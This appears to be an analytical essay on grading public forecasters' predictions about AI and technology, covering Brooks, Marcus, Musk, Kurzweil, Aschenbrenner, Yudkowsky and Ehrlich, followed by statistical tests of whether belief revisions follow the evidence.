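Brooks is a roboticist who co-founded the company that makes the Roomba vacuum cleaner. On 1 January 2018 he published dated predictions about self-driving cars, AI and robotics, and human spaceflight, and promised to review them every January until 2050, when he will be 95. He worded most of them as "no earlier than" (NET) a given year, some as "by" a given year, and a few as "not in my lifetime", meaning not before 2050. As each date passes, he marks the prediction accurate, too pessimistic or too optimistic, without changing its original wording.

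In *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, Brooks (2026) judges that his predictions held up "pretty well", though he was "a little too optimistic" overall. Many readers in 2018 had thought him very pessimistic about the pace of progress, but by his own grading he mostly erred by expecting things too soon.

The format of the predictions makes that record look better. Brooks predicted that electric cars would not reach 30% of US car sales before 2027, and their share in 2025 was under 8.5%. The prediction is correct, but "not before 2060" would have been correct too. A NET ("no earlier than") claim can fail only if the event comes early. When progress is slow, every such claim succeeds, even one whose date is off by decades. Brooks now thinks his predictions about people on Mars were "wildly optimistic", but because he worded them as NET claims, he expects to "check them off in 2032 and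 2036 as having been not wrong."

Brooks's claims still had substance. In 2018, some people took offence at how gloomy his electric car prediction was. When two people disagree about whether something will happen before 2027 and it doesn't, the one who said it wouldn't deserves some credit. Brooks's record is good evidence that he was closer to the truth than the promoters of driverless cars and home robots. It is harder to tell how close he was, because that requires a second date by which the event should have happened, and only one of the 18 rows in his table on cars has one.

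His predictions that gave both an earliest and a latest date have had mixed results. He expected a widely accepted "next big thing" in AI to emerge between 2023 and 2027, and large language models filled that role in 2023, though he says he was lucky with the date and had no idea what the thing would be. He expected tourist flights to the edge of space to run more than once a week at some point from 2022 to 2026, but neither company in the business is now flying passengers. He also predicted that a major city would ban human drivers from a sizeable area between 2027 and 2031, but he writes that this prediction is "in grave danger", since hardly any city has considered such a ban.

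In mid-2026 Brooks dropped the long tables. *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions* (Brooks, 2026) settles ahead of time seven predictions dated 2026 to 2028 and leaves 19 open, none due before 2030. He marked six of the seven, all "no earlier than" (NET) claims, as correct. He introduces the seventh, about tourist flights, as having proved correct, but admits a few paragraphs later that it was too optimistic.

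Brooks's early verdicts are probably right. In one, he judged that driverless taxis won't be operating in 50 of the 100 biggest US cities before 2028. Waymo, Google's driverless car company, served five major cities in 2025 and planned to reach ten in 2026, so it would then have to grow fivefold in 2027 to reach 50. But Brooks is still using a new forecast to grade an old one, when he could have waited 18 months. He marks each early verdict with asterisks, so readers can exclude it.

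Early grading can also be too harsh. In *Hurtling through 2026* (2026), a forecaster scores ten of her own predictions five months early because AI was moving faster than she had expected. She had concluded that one of them, that AI wouldn't be able to get a paper into a top mathematics journal that year, had clearly failed, but when she looked more closely, the case was more ambiguous.

Brooks has loosened his definitions in two ways, with opposite effects. One is a verdict he added in 2025, "hemming and hawing", for things that seem to have happened but not in the form promised. His main example is Waymo, because remote staff can instruct its cars and gig workers close doors that passengers leave open. The distinction is real. During a San Francisco power cut in December 2025, Waymo's cars sent so many requests for human confirmation at dark traffic lights that the delays added to the congestion.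 Still, the new verdict lets Brooks avoid marking himself wrong when most people would say the event had happened.

He did the reverse for the 50-city prediction. He had meant taxis that operate without human help, but he now counts Waymo's as well, which makes his claim easier to refute. In another row of the same table, he predicts that no driverless service in a major US city will let passengers choose where to get in and out before 2032. Waymo's passengers in San Francisco can already choose. Both predictions stand if Waymo's taxis don't count as driverless, but the second failed years early if they do. A grader has to choose one definition and use it for both predictions.

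Two of the developments that have surprised Brooks most since 2018 don't affect his score because he made no specific prediction about them. One was the emergence of language models as the next big thing. The other was SpaceX's Falcon 9 rocket, which had flown 46 times by the start of 2018 and 582 times by the start of 2026. He also nearly predicted that the price of Bitcoin would fall to $200, but sensibly left it out because he knew nothing about the subject. A scorecard covers only the predictions its author chose to make, and most of Brooks's were about machines that move through the physical world, so his record is a poor guide to how fast AI will improve at mathematics or programming.

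He has also made five new predictions for 2026 to 2035, which will be harder to grade. One is that robots' usable dexterity will remain "pathetic compared to human hands", and whoever grades it in 2036 will have to define that term.

### Gary Marcus's yearly predictions and bets

Marcus, a cognitive scientist, is probably the best-known critic of the idea that larger language models will lead to AGI. For 2025 he published 25 predictions: 17 with high confidence, six with medium and two with low. In *Six or seven predictions for AI 2026*, he counts 16 of the 17 high-confidence ones as correct.

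That is a real success, and some of the predictions contradicted prominent people. Musk had guessed that AI would be smarter than any one human by around the end of 2025, and Marcus said it wouldn't. Many of the other predictions were easy. At least nine of the 17 were that something would "continue", including copyright lawsuits, light regulation in the US and language models making things up. Four largely overlap, since a system that invents facts and makes reasoning errors is also unreliable and makes a poor agent. Always predicting no change would have done about as well. Marcus deserves more credit for forecasts that went against expectations, such as his prediction that GPT-5 would not arrive in 2024.

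Marcus's weakest forecasts concern money. In *Review of past predictions*, he admits he was "flat out wrong about investors". He had doubted that OpenAI would raise another large round, but it raised one at a valuation of more than $150 billion. In the same post he predicted, with medium confidence, that 2025 "could well be" the year valuations of major AI companies started to fall. By that October, OpenAI's had reached $500 billion. A year after the post, he predicted that people would look back on 2025 as the year of the "peak bubble", and added that valuations might rise before they fell. This prediction has no deadline, so nobody can grade it until valuations fall.

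Marcus gives himself partial credit for calling 2024 the year of AI disillusionment, and concedes that AI-generated misinformation has so far done less harm than he feared. He also scores his seven main predictions for 2024 as "pretty much right on the money", with a possible asterisk for o3, the model OpenAI announced that December. The asterisk concerns his forecast that there would be no massive advance. He was right if he meant a product called GPT-5, but if he meant the technology, o3's jump on very hard mathematics problems counts against him.

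The best-known bet on Gary Marcus's views about AI is weak evidence of what he believes. In December 2024 he and Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI, listed ten tasks, including understanding a new film, writing 10,000 lines of bug-free code and making a Nobel-calibre discovery. Under the terms in *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*, Marcus gives $2,000 to charity if AI can do at least eight of them by the end of 2027, and Brundage gives $20,000 if it can't. The bet favours Brundage only if his chance of winning is above about 91%, so Marcus could have thought Brundage likely to win and still been right to accept. Both men warn readers not to infer Marcus's beliefs from the odds. Forecasters on Metaculus' *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage* gave Brundage a 17% chance in January 2025, which suggests that the odds he offered were far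 too generous.

Judges chosen by both men will settle the bet, and they may have to decide whether AI *could* do a task that nobody has tried to make it do. Until they rule, each side's count of solved tasks is only an opinion. In *Elon Musk is on a prediction rampage*, Marcus (2026) puts the number at "approximately zero" as of September 2026.

Marcus's clearest miss is about mathematics. Todd reports that when Eric Schmidt forecast rapid progress there in July 2025, Marcus called the forecast "pure fantasy". A year later, *Mathematicians grapple with a 'very rapid and very unsettling change'* (Roytburg, 2026) reported on AI solving "yet another century-old problem", and the proof of the Riemann hypothesis followed in November. "Pure fantasy" expresses near certainty, and if it is read as a probability of 1%, it gets a Brier penalty of 0.98.

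When OpenAI released a large batch of proofs in October, Marcus (2026) objected in *Complementary remarks from Gary Marcus and Terence Tao* that the company had disclosed neither its procedure nor its failure rate, so nobody could tell whether the system was a step toward AGI or a clever trick for a subject where computers can check answers. This is a fair scientific objection, but it doesn't change how accurate his forecast was.

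After the Riemann proof, Marcus (2026), in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with help of Claude!*, called the result "truly, genuinely amazing" but argued that current AI could not have done it alone, because Alpöge had guided it for months. His standard on human involvement hasn't changed, since the 2024 bet already required a discovery "with little or no human involvement". But Alpöge's guidance doesn't justify the verdict on Schmidt unless Schmidt had predicted that AI would do mathematics without mathematicians.

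Marcus's record on reliability and on the arrival of AGI is good so far. When he has been wrong about investment and mathematics, he has tended to expect too little to happen. Few pundits predict a drop in their own accuracy, but Marcus expects to do less well in 2026 than in 2025 because he thinks the field has become more open to new ideas.

### Musk, Kurzweil and dates that move

In October 2016 Musk said that a Tesla would drive itself from Los Angeles to New York by the end of 2017. In April 2019 he said that Tesla would have more than a million robotaxis on the road in 2020. Neither happened. According to Brooks, as of mid-2026 Tesla's supposedly driverless taxis all had a human driver in the car or in a chase car.

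His forecasts about AI follow a similar pattern. In April 2024 he guessed that AI would be smarter than any one human by around the end of 2025, and in August 2026 he said it would do anything digital at a superhuman level by the end of 2027. Marcus describes this as the same prediction with the date quietly pushed back. The newer forecast is slightly different, since it requires superhuman performance but leaves out physical work. But the time left until the predicted date hardly changed, from about 20 months in the first forecast to about 16 in the second, although he made them more than two years apart.

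Marcus is a hostile grader who twice offered Musk a million-dollar bet and got no reply. He also complains that Musk often says things like "for sure", though the 2024 forecast included both "my guess" and "probably". But he is right that Musk's errors run in one direction, which is also the direction that helps Tesla's share price. A motive doesn't make a forecast wrong, but it is a reason to expect the next error to be in the same direction. The size of the error depends on the subject. Musk's forecasts about cars were off by years, while Todd's comparison suggests that AI company leaders as a group have made forecasts about AI that were only moderately too early.

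Kurzweil, an inventor and futurist, has made hundreds of predictions about technology since the 1990s. His admirers cite an accuracy rate of 86%. In *Ed Zitron's AI prediction track record*, Luu reports checking the same predictions and finding 7% correct. Luu also mentions a 2001 prediction of unbounded lifespans by 2011. Volunteers organised by the researcher Stuart Armstrong rated Kurzweil's forecasts for 2009 much more favourably than Luu did, but judged more than half of those for 2019 false.

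The gap between 86% and 7% must come from how graders read the predictions, not from different facts. Kurzweil often predicts that a technology will be common or routine, and one reader will accept a laboratory prototype where another wants to see it in most homes. For a record like this, a percentage is close to useless without the verdict on each prediction. Still, all the outside grades indicate that he expected things too soon. In fairness, he has kept to his most famous forecast, human-level AI by 2029, for more than two decades. Most experts found that date absurd when he first gave it, and it now looks fairly ordinary, but it is only one forecast and it hasn't been settled yet.

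Luu finds the same habit in Ed Zitron, a widely cited critic of the AI industry, who said in November 2024 that Meta was "kind of a dying company" and that the big technology companies no longer knew how to grow. Meta's revenue rose by 22% in 2025 and by 30% in the first half of 2026, and Google's and Microsoft's also grew quickly. Luu compares Zitron to Kurzweil because someone who says progress is about to stop can postpone the date after each failure just as easily as someone who promises a miracle. Luu thinks Zitron's reasoning was bad as well as his predictions, but cautions that a prediction can be right for bad reasons or wrong despite good ones, so a grader should judge the argument as well as the result.

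### Leopold Aschenbrenner's essay after two years

OpenAI dismissed Aschenbrenner in spring 2024. That June he published *Situational Awareness*, a 165-page essay that predicted AGI by 2027, trillion-dollar computing clusters and a race between the US and China. Enough of its claims have dates for outsiders to grade them.

For *How did Leopold do* (2026), Jamie Harris had Claude check the main claims in Leopold Aschenbrenner's essay against the evidence available in March. The clearest miss was the prediction that AI revenue would be running at $100 billion a year by mid-2026, since the best figure Claude could find was $60 billion. One reader replied that being out by less than a factor of two wasn't bad, particularly since it wasn't yet April. By Todd's account, OpenAI and Anthropic together passed $100 billion in July. That makes the prediction one of the essay's best if it covers the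 whole industry. If it requires a single company to reach $100 billion, it still failed, because Anthropic was at about $65 billion in September.

Dubach (2026), in *Leopold Aschenbrenner*, found in May that eight of Aschenbrenner's predictions about technology and infrastructure had come true and eight about politics and the economy had failed. The successes include the shortage of electricity for data centres and the gains from letting models think for longer. Dubach attributes the split to Aschenbrenner's habit of telling one vivid story with dates attached instead of giving a spread of probabilities. Such a story works for regular trends, such as those in computing power or investment, but fails for outcomes that depend on elections and coalitions.

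The explanation is plausible, but sixteen claims are a small selection from 165 pages, and a different selection could change the balance. One of the confirmed predictions also rests on the chipmaker AMD's estimate that its market will reach a trillion dollars, which is itself a forecast. The largest claims remain open. Aschenbrenner expects AGI by the end of 2027 and, as Dubach notes in *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, a government takeover of the leading AI companies' work by 2027 or 2028. So far his record shows no clear lean on the speed of the technology, but he seems to have expected governments to act faster than they have.

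### Eliezer Yudkowsky's claims and bets

Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, has argued for two decades that superhuman AI would by default kill everyone. He seldom gives dates, so his main claim is a forecast about the outcome, which can't be proved wrong before superhuman AI exists.

Yudkowsky's best-known bet looks like an exception. In 2017 the economist Bryan Caplan paid him $100, and Yudkowsky owes Caplan $200, adjusted for inflation, if AI hasn't ended the world by the start of 2030. Caplan paid first because he couldn't collect after the world ended. A patient investor could have taken Yudkowsky's side without expecting any doom, because $100 that earns about 5.5% a year above inflation doubles in 13 years. Accepting the bet implies at least a 50% chance of doom by 2030 only if those returns are ignored. The bet probably won't provide any evidence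 before 2030, and a win for Caplan would show only that AI hadn't ended the world by then.

A bet about speed was more informative. In early 2022 Yudkowsky gave at least a 16% chance that AI would win the mathematics gold medal by 2025, which it did. Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, gave 8%. Yudkowsky's Brier penalty was 0.71 and Christiano's 0.85, compared with 0.95 for the superforecasters, who gave 2.3%. Because Yudkowsky gave the event twice the probability Christiano did, someone who had considered their views of AI progress equally likely should have come to favour Yudkowsky's by about two to one. The result is modest evidence about the speed of AI progress, but it doesn't help predict whether AI will kill anyone.

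Yudkowsky's reaction to the Riemann proof mixes a criticism of forecasters with a warning about extinction. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, quotes him as calling it the one mathematical result that people had named in advance as an "obvious coal mine canary" for dangerously advanced AI. Yudkowsky also notes that a week earlier forecasters still expected the proof in 2035, which is a fair point against them. He then compares the proof to a company announcing a million tons of partly enriched uranium, and warns that the same methods may produce an extinction-level threat in the "unpredictably immediate future". That phrase sets no deadline, so no year that passes without such a threat could prove the warning wrong.

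The most thorough criticism of Yudkowsky's record came in 2022 from Ben Garfinkel, an AI governance researcher, who concluded that people were deferring to Yudkowsky too much. Garfinkel noted that around 1999 Yudkowsky expected nanotechnology to arrive by 2010 and probably destroy humanity, and that around 2001 he thought his small institute might build superhuman AI by about 2010. Yudkowsky and his defenders replied that he had been about 20 at the time and had long since disowned those views. They also objected that a list of mistakes that leaves out the successes isn't a track record, though Garfinkel had said openly that he was focusing on the negative side.

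Both replies have some merit, but the first needs to apply to everyone. Marcus counts warnings from his 2001 book among his successes. A grader who counts those also has to count Yudkowsky's errors from the same year, or start both records later. The early errors are also more informative than their age suggests, because they have the same form as Yudkowsky's present view, in which a new technology arrives suddenly and kills everyone unless a few people act in time. They show that he has been confident of something similar before and was mistaken, though not that his present view is wrong.

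### Paul Ehrlich and the commodity bet

Ehrlich, a biologist, became famous in 1968 with *The Population Bomb*, which predicted mass starvation. On the first Earth Day, in 1970, he warned that all important animal life in the sea would be extinct within ten years. In 1971 he said he would take even money that England would not exist in 2000. Luu collects these predictions and had expected Ehrlich to argue that his warnings had helped prevent the disaster, or that the world had been lucky. Instead, Ehrlich said in 2015 that his language "would be even more apocalyptic today".

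He also lost a famous bet with the economist Julian Simon, who thought human ingenuity would keep resources plentiful. In 1980 Simon let Ehrlich choose any raw materials and any period longer than a year. Ehrlich and two colleagues picked copper, chromium, nickel, tin and tungsten, and bought $200 worth of each on paper. If the total value after inflation had risen by 1990, Simon would pay the difference, and if it had fallen, Ehrlich would. All five metals became cheaper in real terms, and Ehrlich sent Simon a cheque for $576.07.

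Simon's win over Ehrlich owed a good deal to the bet's starting date, although the bet was an excellent test by the usual standards. Both men agreed on the terms beforehand, the prices were public and neither could reinterpret the result. But the economists Katherine Kiel, Victor Matheson and Kevin Golembiewski later worked out who would have won the same bet in other ten-year periods since 1900, and found that Ehrlich would have won in more than half of them. The bet began in 1980, soon after a decade of sharp rises in commodity prices, so prices had a long way to fall. Simon may still have been right about resources in the long run.

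The five metals in the bet between Paul Ehrlich and Julian Simon provided fewer than five independent tests, because a recession or a boom moves all their prices together. Prices are also only a rough measure of what the two men disagreed about. Ehrlich's famine forecasts failed much more clearly than his tungsten forecast, and they would be stronger evidence against him even if he had won the bet.

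### Self-grading and outside grading

People who grade their own predictions know what they meant by any vague wording, but they are also tempted to remember a meaning that fits the outcome better. The State of AI Report, an annual review of the field, is one of the better examples of self-grading. Each edition ends with about ten predictions for the next 12 months, and the following edition grades each one as a hit, partial hit or miss and explains why. State of AI Report (2026) reports a record of 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses across 69 predictions.

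The success rate is 48% if the 13 partial hits get no credit, 57% if they get half credit, and 67% if they get full credit. Five of the ten predictions made in 2025 were partial hits, so half credit raises the rate for that year from 20% to 45%. The publishers advise readers to treat partial hits "with appropriate suspicion".

It is also hard to say whether 57% is good. The publishers reasonably argue that most of the predictions are about unlikely events, such as the collapse of a particular acquisition, and that predicting nothing unusual would score well but be useless. But the predictions have no probabilities attached, so nobody can check their calibration. A 57% hit rate would mean the publishers were underconfident if they thought each event was 30% likely, and overconfident if they thought it was 90% likely.

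The pattern of errors is more informative than the total. An analysis of the forecasts up to 2024, which gives half credit for partial hits, scores predictions about industry at 75% and those about investment and geopolitics at 38% each. Most of the misses were too early. In 2018, for example, the report predicted that access to Taiwanese and South Korean chipmakers would become an explicit part of the US–China trade war within a year. This happened by 2022. Tetlock's experts defended such misses by saying that "only the timing was off", but the publishers count this prediction as a miss.

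Outside graders aren't judging their own predictions, but they may, like Marcus grading Musk, have a reputation tied to one side of the argument. Most graders disclose less than Luu, who reports holding ordinary index funds, having failed an interview at an AI company and having no strong view for or against AI. Harris and Dubach, working two months apart, both gave Aschenbrenner's essay a mixed verdict but emphasized different failures. A useful grader lists every claim with its original wording, its date and the reason for the verdict, so that readers can disagree about a few items without discarding the rest.

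### Letting AI models do the grading

Language models can now read years of someone's posts in hours. The largest attempt so far is davegoldblatt's *Analysis of Gary Marcus's AI Claims Shows He's More Right Than Wrong* (2026). davegoldblatt used Claude and ChatGPT to extract 2,218 testable claims from the 474 posts Marcus had published on Substack since May 2022, and to score them against the evidence as of 2 March 2026. Among the claims that could be checked, Marcus was right more often than wrong, and he was most accurate when he was specific and technical.

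The method's obvious weakness is that language models are judging claims about language models. In a discussion on frontpage, the dataset's author concedes this and says he has no good solution beyond making the data public for people to check. No human had verified the verdicts. ChatGPT compared the claims with AI companies' own documentation, which is unlikely to confirm that a company's product is unsafe or overpriced. The headline numbers come from Claude's own judgment, with no published list of evidence. The two models agreed on the clearest groups of claims, such as those about security flaws, but agreement between two models with similar training data is weaker evidence than agreement between two independent people.

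Counting claims one by one can also inflate a forecaster's score. Several commenters note that Marcus often uses a safe claim, such as that language models make mistakes, to support a much bolder one, such as that the industry will crash. If he makes the safe claim 50 times and the bold one twice, a simple tally will score him at 96% even if the bold claim, for which he is best known, is wrong. One commenter suggests linking the claims into chains, so that a true premise earns less when he uses it to support a false conclusion. A simpler remedy is to group the claims by subject and score each subject once, with the groups fixed before anyone sees the verdicts. Grouping would also reduce Kurzweil's hundreds of predictions to a smaller number, and Marcus's 17 high-confidence predictions for 2025 to perhaps ten.

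## Testing whether revisions follow the evidence

Many of the most important claims about AI can't be scored yet because they are unresolved. But if a forecaster has given a probability for the same event several times, a grader can examine the changes without waiting for the outcome or knowing the right probability when each forecast was made.

### If you know which way you will revise, revise now

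Imagine someone who gives a 30% chance that an AI will run a profitable company unaided by 2030, and adds that by next summer they expect to be saying 50%. Then 30% isn't their real estimate. If they already expect the coming evidence to push them up, they should count it now. A rational forecaster's expected future probability equals the present one:

expected value of tomorrow's p = today's p

Mathematicians call this the *martingale property*. It requires the possible revisions, weighted by how likely each is, to average to zero. Rises don't have to be as likely as falls, or alternate with them. *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating* (Augenblick and Rabin, 2019) gives the example of a politician who will win an election unless he makes a gaffe. If three weeks remain and each brings an even chance of a gaffe, an observer should put his chance of winning at 12.5%,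 then raise it to 25%, 50% and finally 100% as each week passes without one. Every revision is upward, but none is a mistake, because each week the forecast was equally likely to drop to zero.

Forecasts of AI catastrophe often give the chance of a disaster by a set deadline. Someone who thinks each year carries a 3% risk should put the chance of a disaster within nine years at 24%. After one quiet year, the figure should fall to 22%, and after another, to 19%. These small reductions don't show that the forecaster was too alarmed to begin with. A forecaster who stays at 24% as the deadline approaches must think the risk per year is rising, and a reader can fairly ask why.

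### Movement and uncertainty

Since a single run of revisions in one direction can be innocent, Augenblick and Rabin compare how much a person changes their mind with how much they seem to have learned. They define

movement = the sum of (new p − old p)² over all revisions

uncertainty = p(1 − p)

Uncertainty is 0.25 when p is 50% and zero when p is 0% or 100%. A rational forecaster's expected movement over any period equals the expected fall in their uncertainty, whatever the subject and however the news arrives.

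Their example is the chance that two tosses of a fair coin both land heads. The chance starts at 25%, so the initial uncertainty is 0.25 × 0.75 = 3/16.

| Tosses | Chance of two heads | Movement |
|---|---|---|
| Heads, heads | 25% → 50% → 100% | 5/16 |
| Heads, tails | 25% → 50% → 0% | 5/16 |
| Tails, heads | 25% → 0% → 0% | 1/16 |
| Tails, tails | 25% → 0% → 0% | 1/16 |

The four cases are equally likely, and their average movement is 3/16, the same as the initial uncertainty. No single case has a movement of 3/16, so the test needs many questions.

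The proof takes one line of algebra. For one revision, movement minus the fall in uncertainty simplifies to

(2 × old p − 1) × (old p − new p)

The new p equals the old p on average, so the expression averages zero. It is positive when forecasts above 50% tend to fall or forecasts below 50% tend to rise, so *excess movement* means a tendency to drift back towards 50%. The test can't detect any error in a revision that starts at exactly 50%.

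A commentator might raise their probability of AGI by 2030 from 40% to 70% after an impressive demonstration, lower it to 35% after a disappointing product, raise it to 65%, and then return to 40%. The movement is 0.365, but the uncertainty is 0.24 at both the start and the end. The commentator has already moved more than a rational forecaster would expect to over the whole life of the question, and is no more certain than before.

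Even so, one such series proves little. For a question that starts at 50%, Augenblick and Rabin prove that a rational forecaster's total movement will exceed 2.69 at most 5% of the time, and their calculations suggest that the true limit is about 1.31. A swing between 35% and 65% adds 0.09, so reaching 1.31 would take about 15 such swings.

A single series of tiny revisions can't show that a forecaster revises too little. In the politician's case, if the risk of a gaffe is spread over hundreds of days, a rational observer may rise gradually from 50% to 100% with almost no movement as measured here. Augenblick and Rabin's strictest method can't set a lower limit on total movement even with 20 independent questions that start at 50%. With 200 such questions, the expected total is 50, and a total below 14.6 would be suspicious.

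Their practical version of the test averages over many revisions and needs less data. They recommend using it only when total movement is at least 3. A rational forecaster would expect to produce that much movement over 12 questions that start at 50%, or about 33 that start at 10%. Few AI commentators have published that many series of probabilities. Those who have were often forecasting several benchmarks that the same new model would affect, so their questions provide less evidence than the same number of unrelated ones.

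### Which errors the test detects

Four common biases affect a person's revisions in different ways. Suppose five people each give a 20% chance that a new training method works, and then see the result of a trial that is right 80% of the time. One updates by Bayes' rule. The other four each show a different bias, giving either the trial or their starting view double or half its proper weight.

| Person | After a favourable trial | After an unfavourable trial | Movement divided by fall in uncertainty |
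|---|---|---|---|
| Rational | 50% | 6% | 1.0 |
| Overreaction (too much weight on the trial) | 80% | 2% | 1.4 |
| Base-rate neglect (too little weight on the starting view) | 67% | 11% | 3.5 |
| Underreaction (too little weight on the trial) | 33% | 11% | 0.5 |
| Confirmation bias (too much weight on the starting view) | 20% | 2% | 0.2 |

The last column averages over the two results, which occur 32% and 68% of the time. Overreaction and base-rate neglect produce too much movement, while underreaction and confirmation bias produce too little. The person with confirmation bias most resembles a permanent pessimist about speed. Good evidence for the method leaves their forecast at 20%, and evidence against the method lowers it to 2%.

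Adding the final outcome to the series can reverse this. Someone with strong confirmation bias often becomes nearly certain of the wrong answer, and the jump when the truth comes out can make their total movement too high.

The extreme case is a forecaster who says p to every question and never moves. Until the questions resolve, both their movement and their fall in uncertainty are zero, so they pass perfectly. If the grader adds the outcomes, and a share q of the events happen, the average excess movement is

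q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² − p(1 − p) = (q − p)(1 − 2p)

Someone who always says 10% while 40% of the events happen has an excess of 0.24. By this measure they move far too much, even though they never changed their mind, because each event that happens counts as a move from 10% to 100%. Their excess would be zero if 10% of the events happened, and someone who always says 50% has an excess of zero however many happen. So when a forecaster never revises, the test detects some miscalibration but not the failure to revise.

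Augenblick and Rabin point out that a person who ignores a piece of evidence altogether can still pass the movement test, because their probabilities are the same as those of a rational person who never saw it. A calibration check can miss a forecaster who forgets everything except the latest piece of news, since their forecasts can be perfectly calibrated while swinging back and forth for years. The movement test easily detects those swings.

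### Revisions in the Good Judgment Project

Augenblick and Rabin applied the test to 593,218 probabilities that 3,408 Good Judgment Project volunteers gave for 291 world events. On average the volunteers moved 20% more than their gain in certainty justified, and 64% of them moved too much. Reporting errors could produce the same pattern, but they would have to be implausibly large, with a standard deviation of 13 percentage points for a belief of 50%. Random fluctuations in the volunteers' opinions could also produce it. These would be a fault in their forecasting, and would fit Satopää and colleagues' finding that noise was the largest source of error in this tournament. Prices on the betting exchange Betfair moved about 5% too much, and an algorithm's live odds for baseball games moved 7% too little.

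Excess movement also seems to be a lasting trait. The correlation between people's excess movement in the first and second halves of a year was 0.23 overall and 0.71 among those who made more forecasts than average. The measure is therefore useful for judging individuals who forecast often.

Atanasov, Witkowski and colleagues (2020), in *Small steps to accuracy*, used more than 400,000 forecasts from the same tournament to find out which revision habits correlate with accuracy. They measured three habits separately. *Frequency* is the number of different forecasts a person makes per question, *size* is the average change between them, and *confirmation propensity* is the share of a person's forecasts that repeat their previous one. Someone who enters 25%, 25%, 45% and then 9% has a frequency of 3, an average size of 28 points and a confirmation propensity of 25%.

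The main sample was 515 people who worked alone. They averaged two forecasts per question and changed them by 20 points at a time, while superforecasters, who worked in teams, averaged 5.1 forecasts and changed them by 11 points. To test whether updating habits predicted accuracy on new questions, the researchers measured each person's habits on half of their questions and their accuracy on the other half. The table splits people at the median for update size and for update frequency. Its scores are half the published ones, to match the Brier scale used here.

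| Usual revisions | Brier score | Miscalibration | Discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large and infrequent | 0.216 | 0.012 | 0.087 |
| Small and infrequent | 0.197 | 0.005 | 0.100 |
| Large and frequent | 0.187 | 0.007 | 0.112 |
| Small and frequent | 0.146 | 0.001 | 0.147 |

People who made small, frequent revisions forecast most accurately, mostly because they were better at telling events that would happen from events that wouldn't. People who revised in small steps had more accurate first forecasts, so they had less to correct. Those who revised often made first forecasts no better than anyone else's, but their last forecasts were the most accurate.

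Small revisions are therefore more a sign of skill than a method to copy. When the researchers recalculated everyone's forecasts with revisions 30% smaller, the error of the last forecasts rose by up to 4%. Revisions 20–30% larger would have cut the error by 0.3%. That points to mild underreaction, yet the movement test finds too much movement in the same tournament. Both can be true because the recalculation scores only the last forecasts, while the movement test also counts every pointless swing before them. Overconfident first forecasts add to the excess movement too, because they leave little uncertainty to remove and require large revisions when they are wrong.

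The evidence about confirming is the weakest of the three. In Scientific American's *How the Best Forecasters Predict Events Such as Election Outcomes*, Atanasov writes that people who often confirmed their earlier answers were generally inaccurate. In the study, the simple correlation between confirming and error was only 0.03. A small link appeared once the researchers allowed for the other two habits. The study therefore gives little reason to distrust a commentator who repeats the same number every January, though there may be other reasons to.

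The advantage of small steps may also be weaker for questions about AI. About three-quarters of the questions with a clear status quo ended with no change. On the many questions where the deadline passed without the event, a forecaster could gain just by lowering the probability a little as time ran out. On the remaining questions, the link between small steps and accuracy was about a third as strong and could have been due to chance, while the link between frequent updates and accuracy held up better. Atanasov and colleagues warn that their results may not apply where big jumps are common, as in drug trials. Scores on AI benchmarks often jump too. When OpenAI announced that o3 had scored more than ten times the previous best on FrontierMath, a careful forecaster had good reason to make a large revision.

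A record of revisions is useful even when few questions have resolved. How often a person revised their forecasts on one half of their questions had a correlation of 0.98 with how often they did so on the other half, compared with 0.75 for accuracy.

### Timelines given as a single year

The movement test works because probabilities have a fixed scale from 0% to 100%, but forecasters usually give AI timelines as a single year, which has no such scale. If someone's expected date for AGI goes from 2040 to 2030 and then to 2045, a reader can't tell whether these changes are erratic without knowing how unsure the person was at the start.

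For expected values, Augenblick and Rabin show that expected movement equals the expected fall in variance, the square of the standard deviation. The squares of the two revisions here add up to 10² + 15² = 325. For a forecaster who began with a standard deviation of five years, and so a variance of 25, that is 13 times the total they should have expected. For one who began with a standard deviation of 25 years, it is about half. If the forecaster never stated a spread, the series is no evidence against them, because Augenblick and Rabin prove that for any series of expected values, however wild, there is some situation in which a rational forecaster would very probably produce it.

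Another problem is that most published timelines are medians, and a rational forecaster's median doesn't have to obey the martingale property. Suppose someone gives a 60% chance that AGI arrives in 2030 and a 40% chance that it arrives in 2050, and will learn next year which it is. Their median today is 2030. Next year it will be either 2030 or 2050, with an expected value of 2038, so they can correctly expect it to move later on average. Forecasters who want their revisions to be checkable should publish the probability of AGI by each of a few fixed dates, and keep the dates and the definition the same.

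### Weak and strong evidence

A person can overreact to some news and underreact to other news. In *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals*, Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler (2021) showed 500 people signals of 16 different strengths about which of two equally likely states was true. A rational person who sees a signal that is right 70% of the time should move from 50% to 70%. People moved too far when the signal was right less than about 64% of the time, and not far enough when it was right more often. They treated the weakest signals as about twice as strong as they were. Based on the researchers' fitted curve, a signal that is right 95% of the time would move people only to about 88%.

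Results from an experiment with abstract signals and small rewards might not apply to professionals with money at stake, so the researchers also studied betting on more than 20,000 sporting events and options on the S&P 500 share index. They couldn't observe how strong each piece of news was, so they used the time left until the outcome as a stand-in, because today's news usually reveals little about share prices in three months but a lot about prices tomorrow. In both markets, prices moved too much when the outcome was far off and too little when it was close.

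Nearly every week's news is weak evidence about AI in 2040. If people treat it as these subjects did, they will revise too much after each product launch or viral failure and too little after the rare result that should settle an argument. In that case, a commentator's strong reactions to headlines are poor evidence of an open mind, and graders should look first at what the person did after the few strongest results. The movement test can also miss this pattern, because too much movement early and too little late can add up to a normal total.

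### Revisions that keep going the same way

Economists have a more direct test for underreaction. They take successive forecasts of one event, such as next year's economic growth, and check whether each revision predicts the next:

this revision = constant + λ × previous revision + error

If λ is zero, the previous revision does not help predict this one, as the martingale property requires. If λ is 0.4, a forecaster who has just gone up by one point will go up by another 0.4 on average next time. The forecaster could have predicted that further rise, so they should have included it in the first revision. A positive λ therefore indicates underreaction, and a negative λ indicates overreaction that the forecaster later reverses.

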